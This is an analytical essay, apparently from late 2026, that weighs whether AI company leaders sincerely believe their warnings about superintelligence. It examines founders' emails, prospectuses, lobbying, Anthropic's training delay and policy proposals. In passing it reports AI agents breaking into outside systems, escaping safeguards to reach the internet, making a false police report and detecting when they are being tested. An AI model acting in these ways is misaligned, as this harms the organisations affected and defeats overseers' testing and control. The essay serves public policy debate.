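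Companies' interests conflict most clearly when they provoke fear, which may help them raise money but also makes voters and politicians want to restrict them. According to Obsolete, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Axios reported that by September 2026 the labs' worst fear was that both American parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who seem baffled that the public has believed them.

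If fear were purely a commercial tool, a company would try to frighten investors, who might put in more money, without frightening voters, who might want a ban. It can't easily do that with a post on X, which both groups can read. The strategic explanations therefore explain private presentations to investors better than public warnings, unless the leaders misjudged how the public would react. Companies often misjudge public reactions, so the backlash doesn't prove that the leaders were sincere.

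### What a motive says about the truth

A statement can be both sincere and profitable. A surgeon who recommends an operation earns money from it and usually also believes the patient needs it. Serazio says the warnings can be both "alarmist and advertising", even if nobody intends them as advertising. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), published by the Indian news site Newslaundry, makes a similar argument. It proposes a "fourth camp" for people who think that AI company bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

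A motive does make a statement weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how often the speaker would say the same thing if it were false:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true / chance of the statement if false)

Suppose a reader gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within five years, or odds of 1 to 4. An expert with no stake in the matter would predict it 80% of the time if it were coming and 10% of the time if it weren't. That expert's prediction multiplies the reader's odds by eight, which raises the probability to 67%. A company head who profits from the prediction might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. That prediction multiplies the original odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability to 27%.

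If a leader would make the prediction whether or not it is true, a reader who thought it 20% likely has no reason to change that estimate. The reader should lower it only if leaders are more likely to make the prediction when it is false. This can happen, since a company with disappointing products may make the boldest promises. But critics would have to show that it is happening, and evidence that leaders have a motive to make the prediction is not enough to show this.

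This reason for doubt also applies only to what the leaders themselves say. Williams distinguishes them from Elizabeth Holmes because AI verifiably works in many fields, while the blood test for which her company Theranos raised money did not work. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that executives often say different things to different audiences, but argues that this is no reason to ignore scientists outside the companies who also think the danger is real. Hinton, for instance, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to make a sensible one.

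To show that the predictions are false, critics need arguments about AI itself, and some offer them. Newport says superintelligence would require many technical innovations that nobody has made. If he is right, short timelines are wrong even if the people who give them are honest. Seymour argues in Jacobin that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that the story of a machine turning on its makers treats goals that are only a manner of speaking as real causes. His argument is less reassuring, because a system can do harm whether or not it has goals in his sense. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face's computers.

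People who dismiss the danger can also have financial motives. Huang, who says he has never worried about AI, runs the company that sells most of the chips used to train it. Anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because he sells AI has a similar reason to discount Huang's reassurances.

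## Testing the explanations against what companies have done

Interviews and essays cost a company almost nothing, so its leaders can warn about superintelligence whether or not they believe in it. A costly signal is an action that makes a statement more credible because it would be expensive for someone who did not believe the statement. AI companies have sent a few such signals, but most cost them little. Their private letters, contracts and lobbying are also useful evidence, because they had different audiences from the public statements and sometimes had legal force.

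### What the founders wrote before they had products

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that its other founders had abandoned the charitable mission he had paid for. The case made many of their private emails public. In May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI existed, Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Companies now use this argument in public to justify the race, but Altman was making it before he had an AI company to defend.

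In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who had co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others, objected to Musk's terms for turning it into a business. They feared that he would end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and could become a dictator. Founders often fight over control of a start-up, but these founders were arguing privately about who would control the world, at a time when OpenAI was best known for a program that played a video game.

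The same court record also contains plenty of calculation. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's budgets. OpenAI announced the billion, but later said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, partly because an unscrupulous group might use its research to build something unsafe. He added that sharing everything was still right for recruitment for the time being. In his 2017 diary, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The founders seem to have believed in AGI and worried about it while also hoping to get rich.

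DeepMind's founders also made predictions early. Shane Legg, who co-founded the company with Hassabis, wrote in December 2011 that his most likely year for human-level AI was 2025 and his mean was 2028. In an interview that year, he said the chance that it would soon lead to human extinction was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". In 2023 he still gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028. If self-interest had shaped his date, one would expect it to have changed as DeepMind went from a start-up looking for money to a rich part of Google, but it stayed the same.

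In his November essay, Amodei cites work on AI's risks that he took part in in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. The paper he links to, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. It shows that he has long been interested in keeping AI under control, but it contains no forecast of imminent superintelligence.

All this counts against the view that the companies invented the danger to sell products. It also counts slightly against the view that evidence persuaded the leaders, because there was very little of it in 2011 and 2015. Selection fits best, meaning that people who already expected AGI founded companies to build it.

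### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so it has more reason to be careful there than on a podcast. In September 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus, the newsletter The State of AI argued that talking about extinction had been "unusually cheap" for the company but would now become expensive. Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would word the risk of extinction.

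According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company shared this concern. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems during security tests.

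The length of the warnings proves little, although it attracted attention. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic, compared with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus. Mills counts 69,800 words for Anthropic, but also 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and poses no obvious existential risk.

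Including extinction among the risk factors is also weak evidence that a company's executives believe in the danger. Wang (2026), reporting for Reuters on SpaceX, explains that risk factors both inform investors and protect a company from later lawsuits. By the time Anthropic filed, its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10%. Leaving the subject out would have been riskier than including it, even for executives who thought his estimate was baseless.

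Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misaligned AI mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down how much the company would pay for safety. If fear attracted investors, a company about to ask them for $81 billion should have emphasized the risk more. Anthropic's managers apparently thought that investors wanted something closer to a normal business. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies predict doom to attract investors, at least in Anthropic's case.

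The promise of superintelligence is a different case, because Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A month later, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on this process. The two positions are compatible, since the limit is meant to stop only the fully automated version, but investors heard a rather different emphasis from readers of his essays.

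SpaceX is similarly more cautious in its risk factors than in its forecasts. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says that progress in AI, space and connectivity will lead to "an age of abundance", and it expects to start launching AI data centres into orbit as early as 2028. In the risk factors, it concedes that nobody has ever operated a data centre in orbit and that its timelines may slip. Wang found these warnings far more cautious than Musk's public statements. The risk factors, which the company's lawyers wrote, are a better guide to its confidence in a date.

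Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted a draft prospectus in June. The draft is confidential, so it can't be compared with Altman's speeches.

Some people have cited the danger of AI to discourage investors. Before SpaceX's share sale, two former OpenAI employees and several nonprofits wrote to prospective buyers about "unpriced risks" at Musk's AI company, according to a news report republished by Encode AI, an advocacy group. They evidently didn't expect a reputation for dangerous AI to raise the share price.

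### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it got rights only to technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. For several years, a declaration that it had arrived could therefore have been worth many billions of dollars.

| Date | What AGI meant for the contract |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's rights exclude AGI; OpenAI's board decides when it exists |
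| 2023 | a further agreement links AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit, as The Information later reported |
| October 2025 | an independent panel has to confirm any declaration; Microsoft's rights to models run to 2032, even after AGI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run to 2030, whatever its technology achieves |

The original clause suggests that OpenAI took AGI seriously, since it would have had little reason to negotiate over the ownership of a mere slogan. Microsoft's agreement suggests that it thought AGI was remote, or that it could renegotiate in time, as it later did. The profit test is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's charter, because a company could earn $100 billion from a very good office assistant, while a system that outperformed most workers might earn nothing if OpenAI gave it away.

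OpenAI's board never declared AGI while the declaration had value. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but this committed it to nothing. In September 2026 Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI, five months after the last payment tied to the term had stopped depending on it. A cynical explanation is that executives use the term freely only when nobody can hold them to it. But GPT-6 Astra is also much closer to AGI than anything OpenAI had in 2025, which could explain the change. We can't tell from the clause which mattered more, but we can see that OpenAI applied the term much more strictly when money depended on it.

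### Positions on particular bills

Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. The next month, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act, arguing that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk. In May 2025 Altman told senators that making companies get approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous".

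The two leading companies have taken quite different positions since then:

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), safety duties for the largest models | asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | opposed it |
| Federal moves to override state AI laws (2025) | opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | asked for federal rules to take precedence |
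| California's SB 53 (2025), transparency about safety | endorsed it | did not; asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements |
| Illinois's SB 3444 (2026), limits on liability for catastrophes | opposed it | supported it |

Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have covered his own company. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, while Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

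OpenAI's record looks like an ordinary company's. It favoured regulation in general and resisted rules that would bind it, as Karpf's version of regulatory capture predicts. The whole record is hard to explain as the work of a leader who sincerely feared extinction, although such a leader could still think a particular bill was bad.

Anthropic's record doesn't fully fit either accusation. David Sacks accused it of burdening start-ups, but both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cites this exemption in Anthropic's defence, though Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost. Karpf would expect Anthropic to resist liability, and in 2024 it did ask California to drop penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet hurt anyone. It has since moved the other way. *On Dario’s Second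 Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that complying with a new AI law should not shield a company from being sued.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was good evidence that it differed from OpenAI, but did little to show that it would accept serious losses. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic also refused to join a July 2026 letter defending open-source AI, which The AI Daily Brief says almost every other large technology company signed. Its motive is unclear, because freely available models are hard to control and also compete with Claude.

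Warnings have hurt the companies, since the government may restrict products that their makers advertise as dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that US officials suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in mid-2026 to enforce export controls, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar abilities.

### Promises to slow down, and the delay of November 2026

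AI companies and their leaders did not keep their early promises very well. In March 2023 Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, and later that month signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training its most powerful systems for six months. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team never got it, according to people who spoke to Fortune the following year, and OpenAI then disbanded the team. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and dropped that promise in February 2026.

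Companies actually paused training only after something had gone wrong. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In September, OpenAI delayed training again because an internal model had got around its safeguards and reached the internet. These pauses cost money, but any company whose software was breaking into other people's computers would have had reason to stop and investigate, whatever it believed about superintelligence.

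In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Everything else required other companies or governments to act. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, Hassabis cautiously, as Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, but their support required little of them. An agreement that everybody should slow down also benefits the leading company by preserving its lead, and by September many people thought Anthropic was ahead. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it would not slow down alone.

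*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic slowed down alone, though only slightly, on 30 November. Without being forced to by any incident, the company moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to safety and security. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on better models.

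This is the best costly signal that any of these companies has sent, but how costly was it? Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, getting it six weeks late costs

$16.8 billion × 0.1 × 6/13 ≈ $0.8 billion

or about 1% of what the company had just raised by selling shares. If the model would have raised revenue by half, the cost is about $3.9 billion. Both figures are guesses, and they leave out customers who switch to a rival and never return. Google DeepMind showed no sign of waiting. A day before the announcement, it had credited self-improvement for a leap in its own models.

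The six-week delay adds very little safety directly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The 14-day wait, which is an experiment for now, would matter more because it slows the loop in which AI improves AI. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about two weeks later and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about four weeks later.

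The delay can be sincere even though its benefit is small, because the strength of a signal depends on what the sender gives up, and a company can give up a lot of money for two or three days. But such a small benefit isn't what one would expect from someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance and puts avoiding it above everything else. Amodei answers by citing his worry about authoritarian states and by saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

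Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company announced its training delay 11 days later. If the delay were meant to impress investors, it would have made more sense to announce it before they bought shares. Announcing it afterwards suggests that the company expected investors to dislike it, which makes the delay a more credible signal but the company's candour less impressive. The timing could also be a coincidence.

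OpenAI responded the same day with an essay by Altman and Brockman proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

### People who gave something up

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or else lose the shares they had already earned. He refused to sign, which put at risk shares worth around $1.7 million, or about 85% of his family's wealth by his account. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public and let him keep the shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

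Kokotajlo risked most of what he owned for the freedom to say that AGI might come within a few years and go terribly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), his AI Futures Project now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, a delay that would go against the financial interests of OpenAI shareholders. His reputation and his organisation's donations depend on his being right, but he took the risk before he had the organisation or the fame.

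Hubinger's case is odder because he still works at Anthropic. Shortly before the company's share sale, he wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". An employee seems to have little to gain financially from telling prospective shareholders that.

Larger groups have spoken out at less risk. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing took little courage because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and it asked only for the *ability* to slow down. Still, the letter makes it very unlikely that a few executives made up the fear.

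Kokotajlo is a counterexample to the claim that people make these predictions only when they profit from them. But none of these people shows that superintelligence is close. Kokotajlo chose to work at OpenAI, so the same selection that shaped its founders' views may have shaped his.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who hear about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its current harms, or stressed its benefits. They then rated how concerned they were about various risks.

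The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned participants much more than extinction did.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which people have a fixed capacity for worry and one fear pushes out another. But Kayser-Bril and O'Sullivan are mostly concerned with politicians, and a legislature's time is fixed. A committee that spends its only hearing of the month on rogue superintelligence can't spend it on hiring software, even if all its members care about both. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than hearing three years of speeches. And the experiments measured whether the distraction works, not whether anyone intended it.

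Share-sale documents support the same conclusion as the experiments in one respect. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that SpaceX told investors that agencies around the world were investigating social media and the use of AI over harmful content and other matters, and that it could lose access to some markets. If talk of extinction was meant to keep regulators away from present harms, it had not worked well enough for SpaceX to leave this risk out of the documents.

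### A worked example

Bayes' rule can combine several of these observations to compare three explanations of Amodei's warnings. The first is that he believes them and they govern what Anthropic does. The second is that he believes them but usually puts staying ahead of competitors first when the two conflict. The third is that he doesn't believe them. The percentages in the first row are a hypothetical reader's initial probabilities for each explanation, and the other numbers are that reader's guesses at how likely each observation would be under each explanation. All the numbers are invented.

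| | Belief that governs | Belief that gives way | No belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Worked on AI risk before he had a product to sell | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Played the danger down in the prospectus | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Delayed training alone, after the share sale | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Start × the three likelihoods | 0.016 | 0.0672 | 0.004 |
| Final probability | 18% | 77% | 5% |

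Each final probability is the number above it divided by 0.0872, the sum of all three numbers. The chance that Amodei believes what he says, in either form, rises from 60% to 95%. The chance that the belief governs the company hardly changes, because the prospectus offsets the other two observations.

A more cynical reader might think that an ambitious person without real fears had a 50% chance of working on AI risk and a 30% chance of making the delay for the publicity. "Belief that gives way" is then still the most likely explanation, at 59%, with "no belief" at 27%. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the observations are independent given the explanation, which is only roughly true, so even a reader who accepts these guesses should be less confident than the calculated probabilities imply.

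This calculation applies to only one person. Similar calculations for Musk and Altman would have to include Musk's founding of an AI company in the same month he asked other AI developers to pause, and OpenAI's lobbying under Altman.

The wider set of explanations fares like this:

| Explanation | Best observation for it | Best observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Anthropic's plan, as told to investors, depends on self-improving AI | it played down the danger when asking for $81 billion |
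| Fearsome advertising | Anthropic presents caution as a selling point | officials suspended its models for being too capable |
| Capture through heavy rules | start-ups say that exemptions don't spare them the cost | the laws Anthropic backed mainly bind large companies |
| Capture through weak rules | OpenAI's record on bills; SB 53's small fines | Anthropic's opposition to limits on liability |
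| Distraction | legislators have limited time | Hoes and Gilardi's experiments |
| Recruiting and racing | the emails of 2015 and 2016 | Anthropic's delay while Google carried on |
| Sincere belief from evidence | new alarm after the incidents of 2026 | the founders believed before there was much evidence |
| Selection | Legg's forecast of 2011 | people with no tie to the companies have come to agree |
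| Motivated reasoning | promises that lapsed when they became inconvenient | Kokotajlo's refusal to sign |

### What conduct cannot reveal

A leader who followed the evidence, one who always expected AGI and one whose interests have biased his judgement would all sincerely believe their predictions. They would write the same private emails and might accept the same six-week delay. To tell them apart, we would need to see how their forecasts change when AI progress disappoints, but since 2024 progress has mostly exceeded expectations.

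It is also hard to tell from conduct whether a leader stays in the race out of duty or ambition. Someone who thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in front will raise money, hire aggressively and release strong models, and so will someone who just wants to win. They would act differently only when safety required Anthropic to give up its place at the front. January may provide such a case, because Amodei has said that the delay will continue if he isn't satisfied with the progress on security and alignment. If a rival has released a clearly better model by then and Anthropic still waits, that would be much stronger evidence of duty than anything it has done so far. If it starts on time, outsiders will need its evaluators to tell them whether the work was finished.

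## Acting on a forecast that may be wrong

Governments have to decide what to do about superintelligence before anyone knows when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to defence planning. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and serious enough to need a plan. Early AGI meets the same standard on most of the forecasts described so far.

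### A decision table

Suppose a government is choosing a policy in case superintelligence arrives before 2029. If it does and nobody has prepared, the damage averages 1,000 units across arrivals that go well and those that go badly. Basic preparation, such as outside evaluation and better security, costs 5 units and reduces the damage by a fifth. Adding a pause gives up another 100 units of benefits, and the two measures together halve the damage.

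The government could also prepare now and pause only if it sees a warning sign. It expects an 80% chance of seeing one if superintelligence arrives early, and a 10% chance of a false alarm otherwise. All these numbers are invented.

| Policy | Cost if early | Cost if not | Average cost at 1% chance | at 4% | at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 200 | 500 | 800 |
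| Prepare | 805 | 5 | 13 | 37 | 165 | 405 | 645 |
| Prepare, and pause after a warning | 645 | 15 | 21 | 40 | 141 | 330 | 519 |
| Prepare, and pause now | 605 | 105 | 110 | 125 | 205 | 355 | 505 |

Preparing has a lower expected loss than carrying on as usual once the chance of early arrival exceeds 2.5%. Between about 6% and 69%, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to prepare and wait for a warning. Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gives about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by then, which is a slightly earlier milestone. Both estimates fall within that range, so if Erdil and Kokotajlo accepted the table's figures, they would choose the same policy even though they disagree about the date.

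Other assumptions matter more. If the warning appears in only 40% of early arrivals, pausing now becomes the best policy at a 43% chance instead of 69%. If the damage is ten times as great, pausing now becomes the best policy at about 13%. If a pause reduces the damage no further than preparation does, it isn't worth doing, however soon superintelligence arrives. The table also assumes that a government could start a pause quickly after a warning, which no government has tried.

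A warning sign has to be specific enough that people can agree when it has appeared. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make planners reconsider long timelines: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. The first has arguably appeared, since AI agents have written a C compiler, but METR's latest time horizon, the length of task AI can complete with 50% reliability, is only about a working week. A law that used this sign as a trigger would need to specify a success rate and who measures it.

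Firms and individuals can also avoid betting on a date. Sarma and colleagues advise basing security measures on what AI can do, and workforce measures on what is happening to jobs. A company should therefore protect itself now against AI that can hack, but needn't dismiss its accountants because a model might replace them in 2028. It also makes sense to keep saving for retirement. Someone who stops because superintelligence is coming will be poor if it comes late, and if it comes early and brings abundance or extinction, the savings will hardly matter.

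### Measures worth taking whatever the date

Better security is the easiest measure to justify. AI models have already broken into other organisations' computers, so it would be useful even if AI never improved again. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

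Disclosing how much AI speeds up AI research makes a timely warning more likely. In the table's example, if early arrival has a 20% chance, raising the chance of a warning from 80% to 90% saves 4 units on average, almost the full cost of basic preparation. The public can see little of the evidence because Anthropic redacted much of what METR found.

Kokotajlo made a similar complaint about OpenAI when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September. He said there had been several groups of rogue agents, but OpenAI let METR investigate only one incident and gave it six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also warned that AI systems increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how they will act in new situations.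 If he is right, test results aren't enough, and outside evaluators also need to see how models behave in a company's daily work.

The first three principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay belong in this category. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. None of this requires a prediction about 2027 or 2028, though evaluation costs money and gives more people access to trade secrets.

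Amodei no longer thinks it is enough to keep options open or provide information. In June, he wrote that safety advocates had so far concentrated on measures of this kind, such as transparency laws and data on AI's effects on jobs, because little else seemed politically possible.

### Measures that depend on a short timeline

Amodei's fourth principle is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days for itself. A company loses little by waiting three months to use a model that is only slightly better at research than the last one. The wait would hold it back substantially only if AI were greatly speeding up research, which is when the wait would be most useful.

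Lifland estimates that the full waiting period would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He is more sceptical of Amodei's fifth principle, which would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

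Kokotajlo told the Senate that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested limiting this to something like 10%. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes in her estimates for Anthropic, cutting research computing power to a fifth would slow research to about 45% of its previous pace (the square root of 0.2). It would also free computing power for customers and safety research. But if superintelligence is decades away, the limit would delay useful inventions for little gain in safety.

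He also offered a test of whether a slowdown is real: progress towards automated research at both companies should visibly slow.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, goes much further. Like *AI 2027*, it is a detailed scenario, but it describes what the group thinks should happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms.

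Even with this delay, change would not feel slow. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describes a world in which only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. He told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers".

The plan's main weakness is that someone could cheat by secretly building superintelligence, which becomes more likely the longer the pause lasts. One commenter fears that researchers will find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which data centre inspections would not catch, and wants governments to restrict the sharing of research. Kokotajlo replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter points out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could still use it without telling the other. The plan also assumed that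 superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The group now expects faster progress, which would leave less time to negotiate.

Some proposals are stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while people keep using current AI. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that their bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026), violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to that for unlawfully developing nuclear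 weapons.

A short timeline makes a ban urgent, but it doesn't justify a permanent one. Supporting a permanent ban would require believing that superintelligence will never be safe enough to be worth building, whereas *AI 2040* ends with people building it.

A government can create emergency powers long before it uses them. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a power is reasonable on almost any timeline for superintelligence, if courts can stop officials from using it against companies they dislike. Using it to stop all frontier training would require evidence that the danger is close.

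### Whether a race with China forbids delay

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would get ahead. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) says President Trump supports rapid development for this reason. Amodei similarly calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

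How much delay the argument rules out depends on how far ahead the United States is. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period would use up 3.5 to 5 months of that lead. If the lead is a year, the United States could adopt the waiting period on its own and stay ahead. It would only just stay ahead if the lead is six months, and would fall behind if it is three. A ten-year delay is impossible without China's agreement, however large the lead. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips, which could lengthen the lead, while also seeking cooperation on safety.

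The objection also assumes that the winner would control what it built. In testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) distinguished a familiar race for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage from an unprecedented race towards superintelligence. A country benefits from winning the race for advantage, but it gains nothing from reaching superintelligence first if nobody can control it. China's leaders would have the same reason to avoid losing control, so an agreement is conceivable, though it would not be easy to verify.

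Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. A brief pause would risk part of the American lead for a chance at a much longer joint delay. Whether that is worth the risk depends on China's response, which is hard to predict.

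The two governments have already begun to cooperate on a smaller scale. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). A warning system is worth having whether or not superintelligence is imminent, and it would give both sides some practice at sharing information.

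### The warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a California court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Musk's 2014 comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". It adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the complaint calls recursive self-improvement itself an unlawful practice. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

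The quoted forecasts span more than a decade and describe different dangers. One is a half-joking remark Altman made in 2015 about the end of the world, which the complaint presents as an announcement. The allegations of past harm don't depend on any forecast. They include claims that one AI agent accessed an Australian government healthcare database without authorisation and that another made a false report to the Philadelphia police.

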